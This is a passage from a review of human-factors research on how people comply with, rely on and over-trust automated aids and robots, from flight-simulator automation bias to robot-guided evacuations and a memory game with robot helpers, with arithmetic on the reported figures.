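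People don't keep compliance and reliance fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task with an imperfect alarm. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more. This may be because a false alarm interrupts people and is easy to recognise as an error once they check, whereas they may never notice a miss. People who stop believing an alarm may also start watching the instruments all the time, even though they could still trust the alarm when it is silent.

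In *Automation*, Skitka had eighty students work through a simulated flight with 100 events, such as passing a waypoint or a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking the gauges and map.

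An omission error is missing an event because the aid was silent, and a commission error is following a wrong directive. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and 23% of these students followed all six.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick appear to have later published this experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68. In their abstract, the researchers report that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the events the aid missed but not overall.

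Students with the aid gave 11.2 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events the aid handled properly. They gave 2.3 fewer on the events it missed and 3.9 fewer on the six where its directive was wrong, for a net gain of five. Students without the aid received no directives, so they had no wrong ones to follow on those six events. If people kept responding the same way and the aid's failures were still split evenly between misses and wrong directives, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about 20% of events. People would probably become more careful before then, so the true limit may be higher.

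In a second experiment, Skitka tried four remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average they made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors. Adding a second crew member didn't help, possibly because the co-pilots were busy with multiplication problems. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive didn't help either, nor did telling people that they must verify all directives. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced commission errors from 3.84 with the standard training to 2.59. It had no effect on omission errors, where the aid gives no directive and so nothing prompts people to check.

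### Do people follow an aid as often as it is right?

Someone who has no information apart from a yes-or-no aid that is right 80% of the time should always follow it, and will then be right 80% of the time too. Many people instead follow such a source about as often as it is right, a habit called probability matching. Someone who follows the aid on a random 80% of questions and does the opposite on the rest will be right 68% of the time:

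0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

For an aid of reliability *r* above one half, matching lowers accuracy by (1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1). The loss is largest at a reliability of 75%, where it is 12.5 percentage points, and falls to 8 points at 60% and 4.5 points at 95%.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) looked for this pattern in responses to alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding task and sounded alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate close to the share of alarms that were true. The rest responded to nearly all of them or nearly none. If people can't tell true alarms from false ones, and every alarm matters equally, it is better to respond to all or none, depending on how much harm comes from ignoring a true alarm and from responding to a false one.

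However, the students may have had a reason to answer only some of the alarms. Answering an alarm interrupts the main task, which does less harm at quiet moments. Someone who weighs that harm against the chance that the alarm is real will answer more alarms as they become more reliable, without trying to match their response rate to the alarms' reliability.

Matching is harder to test for when people have information of their own. In Skitka's flight experiment, students responded correctly to 94% of events when the aid's directive was right, and followed 65% of the wrong directives. A pure matcher would follow right and wrong directives equally often. The students must have noticed some of the conflicts between the directives and the gauges, though they missed or disregarded most of them.

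How often people agree with an aid overall also doesn't show whether they are matching their acceptance rate to its reliability. In a simulated search task, people watched video from a ground vehicle and looked for insurgents, while an aid marked each figure on a map as an insurgent or not. They accepted or rejected each marking. The aid was right 93%, 75% or 55% of the time, which meant one, four or seven errors in roughly 15 markings. With the 55% aid, people accepted an average of 7.4 markings, or about half. People would accept about half if they were matching, but also if they caught every error.

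When people also had to respond to radio messages, they accepted 8.5 of the 55% aid's markings instead of 7.4. The effect of this extra work differed significantly with the aid's reliability. It seems to have made people more willing to accept advice that was barely better than chance, perhaps because they had less attention left for judging it. Overall search performance didn't differ significantly between the three aids, or with and without the radio task.

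People may rely too little on highly reliable aids. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people judged whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved their ability to tell signals from non-signals, but the 60% aid did not. People gave the aids too little weight, and this mattered more when the aid was more reliable.

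The signal-detection rule from the previous section explains why. If an aid is equally accurate on signals and non-signals, its "yes" should multiply the odds of a signal by 1.5 at 60% reliability, by 5.7 at 85% and by 24 at 96%. People lose almost nothing by mostly ignoring the 60% aid, so their performance with it was close to the best possible. Giving the 96% aid only a little weight loses most of its possible benefit. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, people accepted most of the wrong advice from a reliable aid. The two results are compatible because Skitka's students could have looked at gauges that were always right, while people judging a faint signal could check the aid only against their own uncertain impression.

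### Following an arrow to the wrong object

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, studied a task in which checking was possible but took some effort. Fifty-six students wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the real room. For five seconds they studied a picture of a target built from toy bricks, then looked for it among 48 similar objects. They searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow that pointed to the supposed target, a minimap that marked its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

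The cues were always right for half of the students. Warden and colleagues had told the other half that the cues might be wrong, and for this group each cue was right in ten of its 12 searches (83%). In the other two, the target was missing from the room and the cue led to a lookalike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was then to report that the target was absent.

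Without a cue, people were right 65% of the time. The arrow shortened the search by about ten seconds, while the icon lengthened it. The next table gives accuracy with each cue.

| | Cue right | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

People's results with a wrong minimap were almost identical to those with a wrong arrow. Warden and colleagues think the icon made people compare the object with its picture more carefully, which took time but helped them catch more errors. People with the arrow had to compare the object with a fading memory.

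Some people who get a wrong cue search for themselves and still choose the wrong object, as people often do without a cue. To separate these errors from blind following, Warden and colleagues use the error rate in unaided searches, which they put at about 30%, as an estimate of ordinary search mistakes. They conclude that blind following explains about half of the errors with the icon and most of those with the arrow.

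Subtracting the ordinary error rate understates how often people follow a wrong cue blindly, because someone who follows blindly has no chance to make an ordinary search mistake. If people either follow a wrong cue blindly or search as they would without it and make mistakes 35% of the time, the observed accuracies imply that they follow blindly in 80% of searches with a wrong arrow and 34% with a wrong icon. This estimate is rough, because the 35% comes mostly from searches in which the target was present, and rejecting a lookalike may be harder when the target is missing. People also took longer to respond when the arrow was wrong, so some of them seem to have hesitated before following it.

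The arrow led to the most over-reliance but also the best overall results. With ten right cues and two wrong ones, accuracy works out at about 76% for the arrow and 74% for the icon, and the arrow was about 15 seconds faster. If people's responses to right and wrong cues stayed the same, the icon would be more accurate once more than 23% of cues were wrong. Where choosing a lookalike does much more harm than searching slowly, as in some military uses, the icon could be preferable at a far lower error rate.

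Always following the arrow would have given 83% accuracy, more than anyone is likely to achieve by combining it with their own search, which was 65% accurate. Warden and colleagues told one group of students that their cues were always right, but even this group reached only 92% with the best cue. They sometimes overruled a correct cue, perhaps because the instructions also asked them to check each object.

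### Noticed errors and beliefs about reliability

People can tell good aids from bad ones, but their estimates of an aid's reliability tend to be too close to the middle. In the insurgent search, average estimates were 84% for the aid that was right 93% of the time, 64% for the 75% aid and 60% for the 55% aid. Estimates for the last two did not differ significantly, and neither did trust in them. Skitka's students thought their aid gave correct directives 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) also found that people underestimated the reliability of diagnostic aids.

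Underestimating an aid's accuracy matters only if it leads the person to the wrong choice. For example, someone who is 88% accurate alone will wrongly prefer their own answer to that of a 93% accurate aid if they think the aid is only 84% accurate.

An aid's errors also change people's trust in it more than its successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reported this pattern in 75 people, who studied a series of images and later tried to recognise them in 40 trials, with an aid's advice in the two-step design. The pattern need not be an overreaction, because a simple learning rule predicts it for any aid that people think is usually right.

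The rule updates an estimate of reliability after each piece of advice:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1 and someone thinks an aid is right 90% of the time. A right answer raises the estimate to 91%, and a wrong one lowers it to 81%. The wrong answer has a larger effect because it was less expected. But trust is not the same as an estimate of reliability, so people may also dislike errors for other reasons.

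In three experiments by Hutchinson, Strickland, Farrell and Loft (2022), 260 students classified ships with advice from an aid. After every decision, the students learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. The aid's reliability often changed without warning. In one condition, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 decisions and then returned to 90%.

On average, the estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true reliability and never fully caught up. Recent answers had a large influence. The learning rule above behaves similarly. With α at 0.1, someone who had correctly believed the aid was 90% reliable would, on average, still put it at about 51% ten decisions after its reliability fell to 30%. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but make the estimate fluctuate more when reliability was steady.

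A two-speed version of the rule best fitted the judgements of 240 of these students. It updates slowly by default and switches to a faster estimate after a large surprise. It fitted better than a model that weights all past experience equally, which would be sensible if reliability never changed. But the best-fitting model varied a good deal from person to person. These students also had ideal conditions for learning because they found out whether the advice was right, which many people never do.

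Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, simulated a search-and-rescue mission in which robot vehicles searched an office building for targets such as terrorists, unconscious civilians or bombs. People worked with two aids, which could differ in reliability. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each aid's actual performance, but not completely. How reliable one aid seemed, and how much people relied on it, also depended on how reliable the other was.

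The size and direction of this effect depended on whether people believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different ones. Some spill-over is reasonable if two aids share sensors or software, because a fault in one is then evidence about the other. If their errors are unrelated, spill-over leads people to misjudge at least one of them, and they may neglect a good aid because the other is poor.

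Ross also found that people were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had just made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error. This runs against the idea of a "perfect automation schema", which Warden and colleagues describe as an expectation that automation will perform almost perfectly, combined with less forgiveness for its failures than for human ones. One possible explanation is that people may take an obvious mistake as a sign that a person is careless and could make more, but see a robot's mistake as an isolated glitch.

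## Experiments with robots that make few or many errors

People tend to follow a more reliable alarm or decision aid more often than a less reliable one, though the difference is not always as large as it should be. Results from robot experiments are more mixed. In some, about half of the people who had used a robot stopped using it after a single failure. In others, people rated a robot as untrustworthy but then complied with its requests. The results below therefore separate what people did from what they wrote on questionnaires.

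### Following a robot that has just failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known result, which comes from a staged fire. Volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot performed poorly on the way, for example by entering the wrong room and circling there. While each volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

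Sixteen more people took part in tests of other failures. For some of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For six, the robot made its mistake during the fire by pointing to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two of the six squeezed past the furniture, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit.

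*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that, over the whole series, 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure followed the robot or stayed beside it. The other two were presumably those who left the dark room for the emergency exit. At least two of the 27 stayed beside the robot, so at most 25 went where it pointed. All 13 people who had seen no failure followed it.

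The sample is small, so the result is compatible with a modest effect of the earlier failure, but not with a large one. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 people in the main experiment would follow it.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) found a similar gap between how people rated a home robot and how they behaved towards it. They invited 40 people to lunch at a friend's house, where the participants found only the friend's robot. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out their choices incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then made four odd requests: to throw away unopened letters, to pour orange juice into a plant, to pick up the friend's laptop, and to log in with the friend's password.

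People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as often. Their willingness depended on the request, for instance on whether its effects could be undone. They seem to have considered the possible harm but given little weight to the robot's record.

The robot's record had little to do with its requests, however. A robot that turns the wrong way in a living room gives its user only weak evidence about whether the friend wants the letters thrown out. The experiment shows that a clumsy robot can still get people to follow its requests, but following a request is different from accepting factual advice from an adviser known to be inaccurate.

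### Did people trust the robot, or the experimenter?

People in a laboratory usually assume that the researchers have planned what happens and will keep them safe. In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted the reasons their participants gave. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) wrote that they were simply following instructions, and eight (20%) referred to the experiment or said that they would not normally behave this way. The 20% figure may be too low, because the researchers did not ask about this directly. Some participants also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer.

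The same doubts apply to the fire experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations the researchers considered: people may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The researchers suggest in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure.

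Wagner and colleagues mention a study by other researchers that partly avoids the problem, because its subjects did not know they were being studied. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time. Fifteen people thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. People evidently defer to robots outside the laboratory too, although they may have held the door mostly out of politeness.

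A second objection is that people in the fire lacked a better option, or didn't see one. Many told the researchers that they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that this may not count as trust, since they define trust as requiring a choice. Following the robot could also have been sensible, because the way back led through smoke and a robot that is bad at finding meeting rooms might still have correct information about where the fire is. To separate the robot's influence from that of the smoke, a study would need a group that met the same smoke without a robot.

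Self-reported trust doesn't resolve the question. In the fire study, 81% of people said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think people inferred this answer afterwards from their actions.

In two earlier online experiments, the same group asked people to find the exit of a virtual maze twice and let them choose each time whether to have a robot guide (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). In one version, people could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In the other, they had to imagine a real emergency in which they would "survive" only if they got out in time. A failing robot either took a long detour or stopped in a corner far from the exit.

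The table covers the 90 people in each version who chose the robot in the first maze. The robot had worked for 30 of them and failed for 60.

| | Used the robot again | Reported trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, robot had worked | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus, robot had failed | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, robot had worked | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, robot had failed | 50% | 35% |

In the bonus version, a failure halved reported trust but had no clear effect on use, since the 13-point difference in the first column could be due to chance. Of the 42 people who used the failed robot again, 20 did not say that they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 said they used it out of curiosity. Others thought that poor help was better than none, or that the robot would do better next time. In the emergency version, both use and trust fell after a failure.

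The odds were about the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference between them. Before the first maze, the researchers told people that a good robot typically led to a $1 bonus, a bad one to nothing, and searching alone to 50 cents. In the emergency version, people typically survived with a good robot, died with a bad one, and survived about half the time alone. In both versions, the robot was therefore worth using if it was more likely to be good than bad. After one failure, half of the people in the emergency version apparently thought it was more likely to be bad. In the bonus version, many may not have cared enough about a few cents to give up an entertaining robot. But the two versions also used different-looking robots and separate groups of people, so the difference in motive may not be the only cause.

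People also have to recognise a failure before it can change what they do. In pilot tests by Robinette and colleagues, some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except near the exit, and people watching a robot bump repeatedly into a wall did not understand that it was stuck. The researchers dropped these failures from the main experiments.

### When a robot's reliability changes

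Unlike an evacuee, someone driving a robot with an automatic mode can take over when it goes wrong. Desai and colleagues studied when operators would do this in experiments published in 2012 and 2013. According to Robinette and colleagues, operators typically stopped using the automatic mode of a robot that performed poorly. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* that trust fell more sharply when a robot's reliability dropped after a good start than when the robot had been poor throughout.

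The simple learning rule from the previous section predicts this, because a failure lowers someone's estimate more if the robot had seemed reliable until then. Manor and colleagues also describe a result by Xu and Howard in which errors at the very start led to a lasting decline in trust. The rule fits this result less well, because under a constant learning rate, later successes would gradually erase the effect of an early error. People may learn faster at first, when they know little about the robot, and then settle on a view.

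People could follow changes in a robot's reliability much more closely when they knew what caused them. *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance* (Talone, 2019) tested this in virtual reality. People guarded the perimeter of an area while a robot searched it for target objects. The robot was right either 90% or 10% of the time, depending on the environment. Some people received full information about its reliability and what affected it, while others received very little. Those with full information relied on the robot more when it was doing well and less when it was doing badly.

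Knowing where the robot works can improve accuracy a great deal. Suppose the two environments are equally common and a person searching alone is right 65% of the time. That person would be right 50% of the time if they always relied on the robot, and 77.5% of the time if they relied on it only in the environment where it works.

Talone also varied the consequences of missing a target, but this did not affect how appropriately people relied on the robot. In the theoretical models, higher stakes justify more checking, so people who responded to the stakes would be expected to check the robot's work more often in both environments. That could improve reliance in the bad environment and worsen it in the good one, which might leave the overall measure unchanged.

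Without such information, people have to notice a change in reliability from the robot's results, which takes longer than they tend to allow. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, had 20 students watch a virtual robot arm sort objects into two bins, one every four seconds. The arm sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of them correctly. Students pressed a button when they felt they knew the arm's reliability, which then rose, fell or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change, and once more when they were confident of the new level. They made these judgements before they had seen enough to be sure.

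Judging how often a robot is right can take more evidence than people might expect. An observer needs nine objects, or 36 seconds, to distinguish a robot that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 25% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. Distinguishing 75% from 50% takes about 40 objects, or more than two and a half minutes. Detecting a rise in error rate from 3% to 10%, which is closer to what a user of a good product would face, takes well over 100 objects. These figures assume that the observer knows which two levels are possible and sees every outcome.

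### Correcting a robot's mistakes

A supervisor who physically corrects a robot has to judge each movement before it ends. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push the arm to the right place whenever they saw fit. Each person supervised 64 placements. Without correction, the arm would have got 25% of the placements right for half of the people and 75% for the other half. People believed that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following a fixed plan.

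Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of a poor robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of a good robot's. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and let its mistakes pass. People also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the good robot's successful placements, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. The researchers suggest that people judge a competent robot strictly and an incompetent one leniently.

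However, the published figures for missed corrections are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues also report that 4.1% of the placements people left alone were failures with the poor robot, and 7.1% with the good one. The poor robot was due to fail 48 times. If people had missed 11.3% of these failures, about five of the 21 placements they left alone would have been failures, or roughly a quarter rather than 4.1%.

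The numbers fit almost exactly if the labels of the two measures are swapped. If people missed 4.1% of the poor robot's 48 failures and 7.1% of the good robot's 16, failures would make up about 11% of the placements they left alone with the poor robot and 3% with the good one. People would then have missed a larger share of the good robot's failures, as the researchers first predicted and as the flight-simulator research on complacency would suggest. The rates of unnecessary correction may have the same problem, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

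The timing of corrections doesn't depend on these labels. When the arm took a direct path, people corrected the good robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the poor one after 14.3. When it exaggerated its movement to show early where it was heading, the times were 13.6 and 14.8 seconds. These differences support the idea that people are less patient with a robot they expect to succeed. The evidence is weaker than the very small p-values would normally indicate, because the analysis treats about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent.

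### Random disagreement from a robot

In most of these experiments, people could see the robot fail. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice that people could not check. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the person answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody learned the right answer during the task.

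People's first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. When it agreed, they kept their answer in 98.8% of cases. After a disagreement, their decision about the missile went against their first identification 61.9% of the time.

These figures also show how well people could tell good advice from bad. Because the robot disagreed at random, about 72% of its disagreements were with right answers. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to 46%. It was 53.8%, which means they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. In the terms of the two-step design, relative AI reliance was about 72% and relative self-reliance about 47%. Their own confidence probably helped, since people who kept their answer after a disagreement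 had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who reversed.

So people could partly tell good advice from bad, but they gave far too much weight to a robot that was no more accurate than chance. It is harder to say whether they were unreasonable. The robot had told them that it was programmed to process imagery but could make mistakes, and following it would have been right if it had been more accurate than they were. In principle, they could have become suspicious because it disagreed with them half the time, whereas a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed in only about a third of the trials. But each person completed just 12 trials, too few to distinguish the two robots with any confidence.

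People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people deferred to the robot because they thought it was competent, not merely out of obedience. But people rated the robot after the task, so they may also have judged it intelligent because they had followed it.

### Attentive robots and different kinds of failure

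Two robots with the same error rate can affect people differently. Manor and colleagues had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that held the key to a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. During the student's turns, the dog either followed along, dancing when the student succeeded and hanging its head when the student failed, or kept its distance and ignored the results.

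The students then solved nine visual puzzles, each after the dog had indicated one of four answers. The dog was wrong on five. The researchers had warned the students that the dog was still in training, and they gave no feedback. Students who had searched with an incompetent but attentive dog chose its wrong answers about as often as students whose dog had found the cubes, and more often than students whose dog had been incompetent and inattentive (p = 0.05). The same pattern was much stronger on the trust questionnaire (p < 0.001).

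Many students in the group with the attentive, incompetent dog explained their trust in emotional terms. Some felt they could count on the dog, and others said it made mistakes just as they did. The dog's attentiveness was no evidence of its skill at puzzles, so in terms of accuracy, relying on it more was a mistake. But the evidence on behaviour is borderline and covers only wrong advice. Attentiveness may have led students to follow all of the dog's suggestions more often, including the right ones, and some students would have picked the same wrong answers without a dog.

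Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated figures went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

The type of failure may matter as well. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). This measure is closer to behaviour than a trust questionnaire, because people lost money if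 they bet on the robot and it failed.

The table gives the average change in the score after the first video, for people who saw the robot fail outright or succeed.

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle and pushed it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |
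| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.31 |

People lost more confidence when the robot moved clumsily or stalled than when it smoothly carried out a wrong plan, partly because they didn't always see the wrong plan as a failure. Of those who watched the robot put the thermos in the bin, 42% thought it had succeeded. Carrying out a wrong plan smoothly is the more dangerous error for users because the robot looks competent while making it. When the robot failed but then completed the task in the same video, confidence changed about as much as after a plain success. Later successes also restored confidence after every kind of failure.

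The evidence that the failures differ is weak after correcting for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.068). In the virtual mazes, Robinette and colleagues found no difference between a robot that took a detour and one that never reached the exit, but both failures wasted the person's time in an obvious way.

### Does a body matter?

The evacuation researchers found very different results in simulation and in a real building. In one simulation, a robot got lost while guiding people to a virtual meeting room before an emergency. Far fewer people followed it during the emergency than followed a robot that had taken the direct route. The researchers tried to recreate this experiment with a real robot in the smoke-filled corridor, where the robot's earlier failure made almost no difference. A physical robot may be harder to ignore or refuse. But the physical experiment also involved smoke, noise,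 surprise and a nearby experimenter, any of which could have caused the change.

A better comparison changes only whether the robot is in the room. Wagner and colleagues describe one by Bainbridge and colleagues, in which people were willing to throw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the same robot gave the instruction over a video link. Like the home experiment, this one tested whether people would follow odd instructions. Social pressure may matter more than the robot's accuracy in such tests.

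The threat-identification study, in which the advice concerned a question with a right answer, found no such effect. Of the 135 people, 66 worked with a life-sized robot and 69 with a projected version of similar height. Those with the physical robot rated it as slightly more intelligent, but the robot's disagreement influenced both groups to about the same degree. The estimate is imprecise, partly because people rarely reversed their answer when the robot agreed. The data are compatible with a physical body reducing the effect of disagreement on the odds of a reversal to a quarter, or more than tripling it.

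In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared virtual robots that looked more or less human. People followed the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one, but they reversed their decisions in most cases when a robot disagreed with them, regardless of how human it looked.

People may respond to the idea of a robot even when they can't see one. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) asked 75 people to estimate lengths on a touch screen. After each estimate, they saw a partner's answer and could move their own towards it. A third believed the partner was another person, a third a humanoid robot and a third a computer, but the same algorithm produced all the answers, which were fairly accurate. The robot group had met the robot beforehand but could not see it during the task.

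People moved further towards the robot's answers than towards those of the person or the computer. Nobody could see their partner during the task, so this difference must come from what people believed about the robot or from having met it. One weakness of the comparison is that the data on human and robot partners came from two separate earlier studies, whose participants may have differed in other ways. The robot's extra influence was largest at the start and shrank as people saw more of their partner's answers, even though they never learned which answers were right.

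## Experiments in which people choose between asking for help and working alone

Most of the experiments described so far gave people advice whether they wanted it or not. In everyday life, people often have to ask for it, which takes time and effort and can be embarrassing. When an experiment lets people choose whether to ask, the adviser's error rate can affect both how often they ask and how often they follow the answer.

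### A matching game with a robot helper

In *Playing Pairs with Pepper*, Yaseen and Lohan (2018) adapted a memory game for a person and a robot. Twelve blocks lay on a table, with six pairs of pictures on their undersides. The player turned over one block, then either chose a second block alone to find its match or said "help me" to the robot. Half of the 20 players had Pepper, a humanoid robot that spoke its answers, and the other half had Husky, an industrial robot that showed its answers on a screen. Both robots were wrong 3% of the time.

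Average trust rose from 2.8 before the game to 3.9 after it with Pepper, and from 3.1 to 3.9 with Husky. Only the rise for Pepper was statistically significant. Yaseen and Lohan conclude that people trust a more humanlike robot more, but both robots ended with the same rating, and a significant rise in one group of ten and a non-significant rise in another do not show that the groups differ.

*Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues, 2019) added a second error rate. Forty people played with a Pepper or Husky robot, which was wrong either 3% or 50% of the time and told them its error rate beforehand. Players started with five points, gained one for each match and lost one for each mismatch.

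When a player turns over the first block of the game, 11 others are still face down, so a blind guess finds the match one time in 11. If the chance of a match is *p*, the choice earns an average of 2*p* − 1 points.

| Second block chosen by | Chance of a match | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess among 11 blocks | 9% | −0.82 |
| Asking the robot with a 50% error rate | 50% | 0 |
| Asking the robot with a 3% error rate | 97% | +0.94 |

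Asking the robot doesn't lose the player any points, so the player should ask whenever the robot is more likely than they are to find the match. The robot with a 50% error rate is worth asking until the player has narrowed the match down to two blocks, when a guess is just as good. The robot with a 3% error rate is worth asking unless the player is more than 97% sure.

The next table extends this to a whole game. The assumptions are that play continues until the player has found all six pairs, that the score can fall below zero, and that a wrong answer points at random to a block the player has not yet seen. The last pair needs no help, because only one other block is left.

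| Way of playing | Average mismatches | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, guesses blindly | 30 | −19 |
| No memory, always asks the 50% robot | 5 | 6 |
| Perfect memory, never asks | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Perfect memory, asks the 50% robot when the match is still unseen | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| No memory, always asks the 3% robot | 0.2 | 10.8 |

Even a player with perfect memory gains about a point from asking a robot that is wrong half the time, and a player with no memory does better still by always asking the robot that is wrong 3% of the time. The error rate should therefore clearly affect how often sensible players ask for help and how well they score, but Ahmad and colleagues report neither figure.

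The researchers report trust ratings and mental workload instead. Players wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers counted peaks, the times when a player's pupil was wider than 70% of its maximum. Only 26 of the 40 players had usable pupil data. Among them, players with more peaks tended to trust the robot less after the game (r = −.41). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −.69.

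The researchers did not adjust the number of peaks for the length of the game, which varied. A player who made many mismatches would have played for longer, with more time for peaks and more reason to be annoyed with the robot. Game length could therefore produce the correlation even if mental effort per minute had nothing to do with trust. The researchers did control the lighting, a common source of error in pupil measures.

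The error rate had no significant overall effect on workload (p = .40) or trust (p = .13). This is weak evidence that the error rate doesn't matter, because the 26 players were split into four groups of five to eight. The number of mistakes players saw also depended on how often they asked for help. Both papers on the game describe some players who relied on the robot completely, some who consulted it and some who did not depend on it at all. A player who never asked saw no mistakes at either error rate, and one who asked a robot with a 3% error rate ten times had a 74% chance of seeing none.

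The effect of the error rate on trust differed between the robots (p = .039). After the game, people trusted Husky more than Pepper when the robot was wrong 3% of the time, and Pepper more than Husky when it was wrong 50% of the time. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that people expect an industrial robot not to make mistakes because its mistakes could hurt someone. The groups were small, so researchers should repeat the experiment before trying to explain the result. The robots also differed in more than appearance, since Pepper spoke and Husky used a screen.

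### Using an aid instead of one's own memory

Asking the robot instead of trying to remember is cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid in place of one's own memory or thought. Psychologists have studied the same choice with simpler aids.

Weis and Wiese (2019), in *Using Tools to Help Us Think*, gave people a task in which they could rotate shapes either in their heads or on the screen with a knob. The researchers varied how reliably the knob worked and, separately, what they told people about its reliability. People quickly adjusted to the knob's actual reliability and used it more when it worked better. But when the researchers falsely described it as less reliable than it was, people used it much less, even though they could try it.

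People's beliefs about their own ability also affect whether they seek help. In *Optimal Use of Reminders* (2020), Gilbert and colleagues asked people to remember to move certain items on a screen in a particular way. Participants could rely on memory and earn the full reward for each item they remembered, or set reminders and earn less per item. This makes it possible to calculate when reminders earn a person more. For example, a person who remembers 60% of the items alone, for ten points each, averages six points per item. If that person remembers every item with reminders, setting them earns more only when each item is then worth more than six points.

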